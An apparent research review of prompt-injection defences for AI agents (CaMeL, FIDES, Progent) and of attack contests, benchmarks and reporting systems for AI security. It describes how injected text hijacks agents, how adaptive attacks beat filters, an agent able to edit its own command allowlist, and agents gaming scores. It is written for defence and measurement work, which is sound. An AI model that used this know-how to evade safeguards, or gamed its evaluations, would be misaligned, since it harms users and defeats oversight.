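CaMeL comes close to the kind of law Schneider wanted. Its design lets us predict that an agent will never take an action its policy forbids, whatever instructions an attacker hides in the text it reads. This holds even for attacks nobody has invented yet, because that text cannot add steps to the agent's program.

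A model that relies on its own resistance to prompt injection can't guarantee that repeated attacks will fail. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. As with jailbreaks, the success rate kept rising, though more slowly than it would have if every attempt had the same chance. CaMeL enforces its rules outside the model, so attempts to trigger a forbidden action should fail no matter how many times an attacker tries.

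The prediction assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, the labels and policy are right, and the interpreter has no serious bugs. If all these assumptions held and the agent still took a forbidden action, that would refute the prediction. In practice, the assumptions are more likely to fail. For example, a user might paste an attacker's text into a request, and the planner would treat it as the user's words. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's policies as Python functions that the interpreter runs before each tool call. Somebody has to write those functions, and CaMeL will enforce a policy even if it allows too much. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that writing policies is a burden, and that people who have to approve too many actions may start approving everything.

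CaMeL gives no basis for predicting whether the agent's text is true. If a user asks for a summary of a document, an attacker who can edit the document can make the summary misleading, and the user may then act on it. Debenedetti and colleagues explicitly did not aim to prevent such attacks.

They also found that secrets could leak through the program's behaviour, for example when an attacker causes an error that depends on private data. This is the difficulty with information flow that Schneider had identified for monitors.

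### Microsoft's FIDES

CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), plans one step at a time, so it can change its plan along the way. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether the source is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. When the agent combines data, FIDES combines the labels. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The summary is labelled untrusted if either document is untrusted.

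FIDES enforces two main policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if it based the decision on trusted data, and it may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

On their own, these rules would stop an agent from acting once it had read an email, because every later decision would depend on untrusted data. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data from the planner, as CaMeL does. If the planner needs some of that data to choose the next step, it can query a separate model that is restricted to a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no to whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker can falsify a yes-or-no answer but can't fit a new instruction into it, so a designer may let the agent act on it.

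Costa and colleagues tested FIDES without restricted answers on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated environments. An undefended agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 injected tasks. With FIDES and its policies, the benchmark recorded three successful attacks, but the team checked them by hand and found that none was genuine.

The table shows how many ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The last column shows the share of tasks that never require untrusted data to determine the agent's actions. FIDES should be able to complete these tasks with a perfect model.

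| Environment | Undefended agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Possible for FIDES in principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% | 95% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 90% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% | 56% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93% | 20% | 48% | 57% |

On average, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. The limits in the last column help to explain the loss, and a designer can work them out before running anything. In banking and Slack, FIDES came fairly close to its limit, so most of the loss came from the rules. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what the policies are meant to prevent. In office work and travel, the model caused most of the loss, partly because it confused the names that stood for hidden data. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed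 68% of travel tasks.

The limit is not exact. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password, which the benchmark counted as a success. The agent had mostly guessed, but it broke no rule because it had used only trusted data.

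CaMeL's reported drop in performance is much smaller. Narisetty and colleagues give its AgentDojo score as 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, although it used almost three times as many tokens. That test used o3, a stronger model than GPT-4o, so the figures don't show that CaMeL is the better design.

The test also favoured FIDES because Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, whereas a company has no such list of future attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Labels are therefore part of the trusted computing base, and mistakes in them can undo the guarantee.

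Finally, FIDES controls only direct flows of information. Someone who can see which tools the agent uses may still infer something about the private data that influenced its choices. To prevent this completely, FIDES would have to forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret. Garby and colleagues (2026) note in *The LLMbda Calculus* that systems of this kind often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and argue that reviewers should examine those relaxations closely.

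### Harder tests in 2026

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, and introduces 60 tasks that all do. An agent defended by CaMeL completed none of the new tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, and no attack on it succeeded. An undefended agent using GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks when not under attack, and 38% of attacks on it succeeded.

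CaMeL was perfectly secure in this test in the same way that, according to Schneider, a system that does nothing is secure. The result was predictable because CaMeL fixes its plan in advance, and Li and colleagues chose only tasks that cannot be completed with a fixed plan. To estimate how much CaMeL would limit a company's agents, someone would need to know how much of the company's work requires replanning.

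Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are particularly hard to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a plan with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. These plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add actions to the plan but could still mislead the agent into taking the wrong branch, for example by making an advertisement look like a cookie notice. Policies are little help because the same click can log in to an account or delete data, depending on where it lands.

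Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive attacks in *AutoDojo*, using a language model to refine injected text over six rounds based only on whether earlier versions had worked. Against GPT-4o-mini protected by the PIGuard filter, the success rate rose from 0% with a fixed attack to 28%. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences tested overall, but it caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models.

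Ma and colleagues also found that the wording of a user's request helps predict whether an attack on an agent without such defences will succeed. When users told an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent to carry out whatever instructions it found in an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page, a fixed attack succeeded 88% of the time. For two groups of more precise requests, it succeeded 43% and 64% of the time. A developer can therefore identify the riskier tasks before anyone attacks.

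Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a set of permissions. A language model writes and updates those permissions, so that part of Progent isn't deterministic. Their attack targeted this model but succeeded only 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack and 25.8% without Progent. This is weak evidence that Progent is secure, because they used a small model and one style of attack, whose milder wording may have made the agent less likely to follow it. They also work for a company that is building similar tools. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

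### Four difficulties

In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues explain why agents are harder to secure than ordinary software. One reason is that an agent's trusted computing base, the set of components its security depends on, often includes the language model. A processor's memory protection blocks a forbidden operation every time, but a model that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still accepts 1%, and attackers can search for requests that succeed. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a base. CaMeL doesn't rely on the model to recognise attacks, but it still relies on the planner to understand the user. If the planner writes the wrong program, the interpreter will run it as long as the policy allows each step.

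The right policy also changes with the task. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. If a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the agent needs permission to open that page and write one comment. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but it has already read text that an attacker may have written. Clearing its memory before setting the new policy would be safe, but the agent would lose useful context.

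It is often unclear where to enforce a policy. A rule about individual clicks is almost meaningless, while a rule such as "don't share anything private" is too vague for software to check. Christodorescu and colleagues describe one compromise, ceLLMate, which checks the messages a browser sends to websites. These messages make it easier for software to tell what a click will do.

Agents sometimes need to follow instructions from outside sources. A tool's manual is supposed to change how an agent behaves, and Li and colleagues give the example of a checkout page that tells customers to log in first. A rule against following any outside instruction would stop attacks but also prevent a lot of useful work. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on where it came from and how much it changes the task.

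Christodorescu and colleagues also analyse which security principles 11 real attacks on agents violated. All 11 violated secure information flow, which CaMeL and FIDES are built to enforce. The attack on Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, also violated tamper resistance, which requires that attackers can't alter the parts of a system that enforce its security. Amp could edit its own settings, including the list of commands it was allowed to run without asking. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend that agents be unable to change settings files like these, and that a person approve any change.

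### How practitioners describe prompt injection now

Many practitioners now try to contain prompt injection because they don't expect to eliminate it. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI's view that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security group OWASP, called it an unsolved architectural problem and urged companies to limit what an agent can do after an attack succeeds (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). A month later, Ana Maria Constantin reported in *AI agent security* (2026) that four research teams had each broken agents in a different way within ten days, all by exploiting the same flaw.

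Some designers use simpler rules than CaMeL's. Willison warns against giving an agent what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Meta's "Rule of Two" allows an agent at most two of these in a session unless a person approves its actions. Fogel considers both rules helpful but incomplete, because researchers have shown that attacks can work when an agent has only two of the three. Some lists of approved commands have also failed because they included the commands the attacker needed.

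Information-flow rules are now available in commercial software. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says that most agents in use still rely on a defensive prompt or a handmade list of permitted actions. Developers who want stronger protection will find it hard to choose among the proposed permission systems for agents because, as Villa and colleagues point out, there are no shared formal definitions for comparing them.

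## The shared infrastructure a predictive science needs

The lack of shared definitions affects measurements as well as permission systems. Published attack success rates against Meta SecAlign, the model trained to ignore injected instructions, range from 2% on a standard benchmark to 100% in a 2026 study of automated attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 32% for replayed attacks that people had written for a contest. All of these figures may be correct, because the researchers gave their attackers different goals, knowledge and numbers of attempts, but for the same reason nobody can fit a single law to them.

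### Shared problems

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a medical trial. Doctors would not compare three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, but similar mismatches are common in jailbreak studies. For a comparison to be valid, researchers have to state what counts as success, which attack goals they sampled and what the attacker was allowed to do. They also need a judge that applies the definition of success accurately.

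Cryptographers have most of this infrastructure without having to build it. Anyone can try to factor the same number or check a proposed answer by multiplying the factors. Cryptographers can also measure the computation needed to factor a small number and use a formula to estimate how much a larger one would need.

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that language model researchers need problems on which results can be measured and reproduced. A typical jailbreak test combines a broad set of harmful requests, an attack that targets a proxy for harm, and a language model as judge, and a small change to any of these can alter the result. Schwinn and colleagues propose testing each kind of harm separately, starting with those that are easy to measure, such as slurs, which software can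 detect in a model's output far more reliably than dangerous advice.

They also suggest training a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a particular hidden input. An attack succeeds if it extracts the key, so the test needs no judge, and the designers know that a successful input exists. This would help researchers tell whether an attack failed because the model is secure or because the attack is poor, which has long been difficult. With image classifiers, researchers can check by letting the attacker change the image without limit. If the attack still fails, something is wrong with the test. That check doesn't work on language models, because even unrestricted attacks on them often fail without a lot of manual effort. But if an attack failed to extract the key, researchers would know the search was too weak.

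The main objection to simple problems is that they miss real threats. Image classifiers that resist small pixel changes can still fail when the colours or the weather change. People have also found that simple rewordings of a request got past most leading language models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. A real attacker also has to get past filters and account monitoring as well as the model.

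Rando and colleagues sensibly propose that researchers state whether a paper demonstrates a real vulnerability or seeks scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge it accordingly. A demonstration can be valuable even if nobody can define the harm precisely. For scientific work, researchers could set artificial limits, such as allowing only jailbreaks that add a prefix of fixed length.

*Claudini* (2026), the study behind the 100% figure for SecAlign, offers some support for studying simple problems. AI agents developed attack algorithms on an artificial task with no harmful content, using unrelated models. Against SecAlign, the best of these algorithms then beat every existing automated method, the strongest of which had succeeded 82% of the time. Progress on a simple problem therefore carried over to a more realistic one. A law would also need to predict the success rate against a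 real product from the rate on the simple problem. The study doesn't show that this is possible, and AI security has no equivalent of the cryptographers' formula for scaling up.

### Public contests

NIST chose the block cipher AES through an open contest. NIST (2001) reports that it accepted 15 candidates in 1998 and asked cryptographers to help analyse them. It held a conference on the results in March 1999, took public comments until April, and then cut the field to five. After another round of analysis, it chose Rijndael in 2000. The contest for post-quantum methods began in 2017 with 69 candidates, which NIST reduced to 26 in 2019 and 15 in 2020. In 2022 it chose four and kept four others for further study. SIKE, one of those kept for further study, was broken less than a month later, so surviving three rounds of public review did not prove that a method was secure.

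In both contests, everyone attacked the same published designs, and a cryptographer who broke one could change the outcome. The large contests in AI security instead ask the public to attack existing models. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran two of these contests on AI agents, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Abdelnabi and colleagues ran LLMail-Inject, in which participants tried to hijack a simulated email assistant.

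| | LLMail-Inject, 2024–25 | Agent contest, 2025 | Agent contest, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 839 | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 2 | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | 461,640 | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | about 3,000 distinct prompts | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Data released | every attempt | attacks kept for a private leaderboard | test software and 95 attacks |

Reported success rates can easily mislead. In the 2025 agent contest, 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, but the paper reports an average success rate of 12.7%, apparently because it divides by users' sessions instead of attempts.

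In the 2026 contest, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the number of successes against each model rose roughly in a straight line as attempts accumulated. These straight lines may reflect how often people reused a few good ideas, rather than a simple law in which attackers find new attacks at a steady rate. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could score repeatedly with one trick, and a single template, barely altered, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This also complicates the comparison with fuzzing, where each bug counts only once and each new one takes more effort to find than the last.

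Dziemian and colleagues are only partly right to call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Their reason is that participants, unlike most real attackers, could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. But some real attackers will be more skilled than the average participant or have more time.

LLMail-Inject is the most useful of the three for fitting a law. Each record gives the target model, the defence, how far the attack got, the team and the time, so a researcher can work out how many attempts each team needed to break each defence. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that attackers needed five to six times as many attempts against a language model acting as a filter as against ordinary text classifiers. They also strengthened the defences after the first phase and invited a second round of attacks, which is closer to how NIST runs its contests. However,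 the data cover only one kind of assistant and two models, both now old.

### Targets that stay the same

A cipher's specification doesn't change after publication, so a bound from 1997 could still predict the danger to CBC in 2016. AI companies, however, often update closed models without announcing it, so outsiders may not know which version they have tested. Schwinn and colleagues give an example from 2023, when researchers published an attack that worked on several closed models. Some of those models soon resisted it, but outsiders could not tell whether the developers had made them more robust or just hidden the weakness.

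Schwinn and colleagues want companies to offer researchers unchanging versions of their models for a guaranteed period. They also recommend models with open weights, which anyone can keep and re-examine. Nobody has yet made even fairly small open models robust, so researchers don't need the newest product to find an unsolved problem. But open models may always lag behind closed ones, and academics could spend years rediscovering mistakes that companies have already noticed.

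A model's behaviour depends on its version, system instructions, temperature and any filters around it, so a useful record has to include them all. Even then, results vary by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same models, many failed. A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence, and a forecaster needs repeated trials.

### Permission to test and somewhere to report

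In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop bringing criminal charges under the main anti-hacking law for security research done in good faith, according to CyberScoop. AI researchers have had less protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven leading developers and found that none gave outside testers comprehensive protection. The developers' terms of service often forbade such testing, and researchers who reported flaws risked losing their accounts. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish people who test in good faith.

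HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organisations with outside security testers, published a standard version of this promise in January. Organisations that adopt it agree not to sue researchers, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. The promise covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls. HackerOne did not name any adopters in its announcement.

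Researchers also need a place to send what they find. Software security has organisations that pass a report to every affected company. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes similar centres for AI, where companies and agencies would subscribe to reports by topic. Meta, for instance, could receive every report tagged with one of its models. The proposal also includes standard report forms, rules for testers and safe harbours.

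In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting flaws and incidents. Only three let people report anonymously, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told the team that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where they were. Of these details, most forms collect only the model's name. This also hinders research, because nobody can calculate a version's failure rate from reports that don't identify the version.

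The team designed FLARE-AI with help from 49 experts. The system has six required fields and sends one report to as many organisations as the reporter chooses. Several organisations have promised to connect to it, but it is not yet known whether it will increase the number of useful reports.

### Records that include failures

Software security uses CVE to name vulnerabilities and EPSS to forecast how likely attackers are to exploit them. AI security has shared names for attacks, in NIST's 2025 taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS, but lacks the records needed to forecast them. To fit a predictive law, a researcher needs to know how many times people tried each technique, against which targets, with what resources, and how often it failed.

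Databases of AI incidents don't supply this either. The AI Incident Database collects alleged harms and near misses involving AI, and the OECD runs a monitor that counts harms and "hazards" separately. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) reports that both draw on news articles and that such databases mostly hold high-level information. Developers can collect much more detail about their own systems but need not share it. Some laws are beginning to change this. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm to report serious incidents.

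The databases are also hard to combine. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared AIID with another collection, AIAAIC, and found only six compatible fields. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that relying on the media leaves out unreported incidents and gives too much weight to large companies in the English-speaking world.

Suppose a database lists ten successful prompt injections against each of two products. If attackers tried 1,000 times against the first and ten million times against the second, an attempt on the first was 10,000 times as likely to succeed, but the products look equal in the database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that, because people report so few incidents, the counts are still a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. A lower bound can refute only forecasts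 that were too low.

The contests do record failures, so they are a better source for finding a law. They don't directly record the effort behind an attack, but LLMail-Inject's timestamps at least show how long a team kept trying. A team may still have spent hours preparing an attack before submitting it.

### Forecasts made in advance

Medical researchers register trials before they begin, so that nobody can change the prediction to fit the result. Some security forecasts have also been published before the result was known. Walker published the estimate for SHA-1 five years before the first collision, and FIRST announces its forecast of new vulnerabilities early in the year.

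Forecasts of jailbreak success are usually less exposed to being proved wrong. Feng and colleagues, for example, published their predictions and results together, so readers have to trust that they did not adjust the method after seeing the results.

Schwinn and colleagues took a step towards accountability in February 2025 by promising to re-examine their arguments after a year or more and inviting critics to take part. One of their expectations has already been tested. They thought outsiders were unlikely to break large numbers of language model defences, as they had with image classifiers, because the work now required too many resources. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve defences they targeted later that year, but they needed so much computing power and human help that Schwinn and colleagues were right about the resources required.

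Failed attacks are also worth publishing, and Tramèr and colleagues published theirs. In cryptography, people who refute a claim can expect recognition and sometimes money, such as Microsoft's $50,000 prize for the SIKE challenge. The agent contests also offered prizes, $171,800 in 2025 and about $40,000 in 2026, but they rewarded people for breaking models, not for predicting how often models would break.

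Gray Swan hopes to repeat its contest every quarter, which would give forecasters regular chances to test their predictions. In 2026, about 60 of 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If the next contest included the same model and similar scenarios, a forecaster who assumes that successes rise linearly with attempts could predict about 60 more in the next 12,000. A result of 10 or 300 would count against the linear rule.

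### Public institutions

The NSA funded a programme to build a science of security. As of 2017, according to the National Academies, four university groups called "lablets" worked on lists of hard problems that cut across disciplines, and the NSA pressed researchers to report their results against those lists. The agency also ran an annual prize for the best scientific paper on cybersecurity and an online network for sharing news.

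The National Academies approved of this approach but described the science as still emerging. Herley and van Oorschot, reviewing the field the same year, were harsher because they found researchers still confusing what they had proved with what they had observed. The programme brought people together and rewarded good papers. Standard tests or shared records of attacks would have required a different kind of project, closer to NIST's contests.

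The UK and US governments' AI institutes have joined that kind of work. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored the 2025 agent contest and coordinated the judging with its US counterpart, and experts from the institutes ruled on appeals. In 2026 the UK institute helped design the scenarios, and staff from both institutes were among the paper's authors. Both institutes received the complete data, while each company received only the attacks on its own models and on open models.

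The institutes therefore hold some of the best evidence for testing a law of prompt injection, but other researchers can't use it. Outsiders could submit a formula, and an institute could run it on the private data and publish the score. Machine learning contests often work this way, with test data that the contestants never see.

### Does publishing attack data help attackers?

Releasing attacks is risky because they can work on models other than their original targets. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 contest also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Waiting to release attacks until the target model is obsolete doesn't remove the risk. Participants wrote the LLMail-Inject attacks for two older models, but when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest on the newer GPT-5 mini, 47% succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues were more cautious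 and released only attacks on one open model, Qwen, and only those that had failed against every closed model.

Someone studying how success grows with the number of attempts needs to know which model each anonymous participant attacked, when, under what defence and with what result, but not the text of the attacks. Organisers could publish this information for every attempt, along with a broad label for the strategy, without giving attackers much help. Without the text, outsiders could not check the judge's decisions or tell whether two successes used the same trick, so a trusted institute would have to do both.

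Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. They designed FLARE-AI not to keep the reports it sends.

### Do models change too fast?

Schwinn and colleagues also consider the objection that AI is advancing so quickly that careful results will be obsolete by the time anyone can use them. This is true of some numbers. The same set of attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who used the old rate for the new model would have overestimated the attacks' success rate almost threefold.

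Broader patterns have lasted longer. The two agent contests used largely different models in different years, and both found that attacks which beat the most robust models tend to work on the others too. The reverse was rare in 2026, and none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Both contests also found at most a weak link between a model's general ability and its robustness. This finding is less certain, because 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link, and studies in which one language model attacks another have found that more capable targets are harder to jailbreak. The same company ran both contests with similar methods, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat them.

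A law can also account for change, as Walker's SHA-1 forecast accounted for faster processors. If researchers measured every new model on the same problems, they could estimate how quickly robustness improves and include that rate in the law.

### Can AI make measurement cheaper?

Careful measurement has been expensive. The red-teamers in *Render Before Reading* cost about $20,000, and the 2025 agent contest paid out several times as much in prizes. AI agents can now do some of this work. In *Claudini*, agents designed, ran and compared attacks on their own, and the researchers tested the results alongside 33 existing methods, with the same amount of computation for each. Establishing a law requires comparisons on equal terms, and few academic groups would have the patience to make so many by hand. *Claudini* argues that every new defence should face at least this kind of test.

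The savings are clearest for open models, because the attacks in *Claudini* require access to a model's weights. Outsiders who want to test a closed product still depend on contests, hired experts or attacks that work through the ordinary interface. People also remain better at some of this work, as they were in Nasr and colleagues' competition. In AutoAdvExBench, an earlier benchmark that *Claudini* cites, AI agents tried to break published defences for image classifiers. The best agents broke 75% of the defences in simplified exercises but only 21% of those in real research code. Agents may also find ways to raise their score without doing the task, so people need to monitor them.

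Most of the progress in *Claudini* came from recombining and adjusting earlier methods, and the AI agents relied heavily on having those methods and their results in one place. On a practice task, Claude Opus 4.6's error was about 18 times lower when it started with the full library than when it started with a single method, even though it could search the internet in both cases. GPT-5.5's error was about six times lower. Shared records may therefore become more valuable as AI takes over more of the research.
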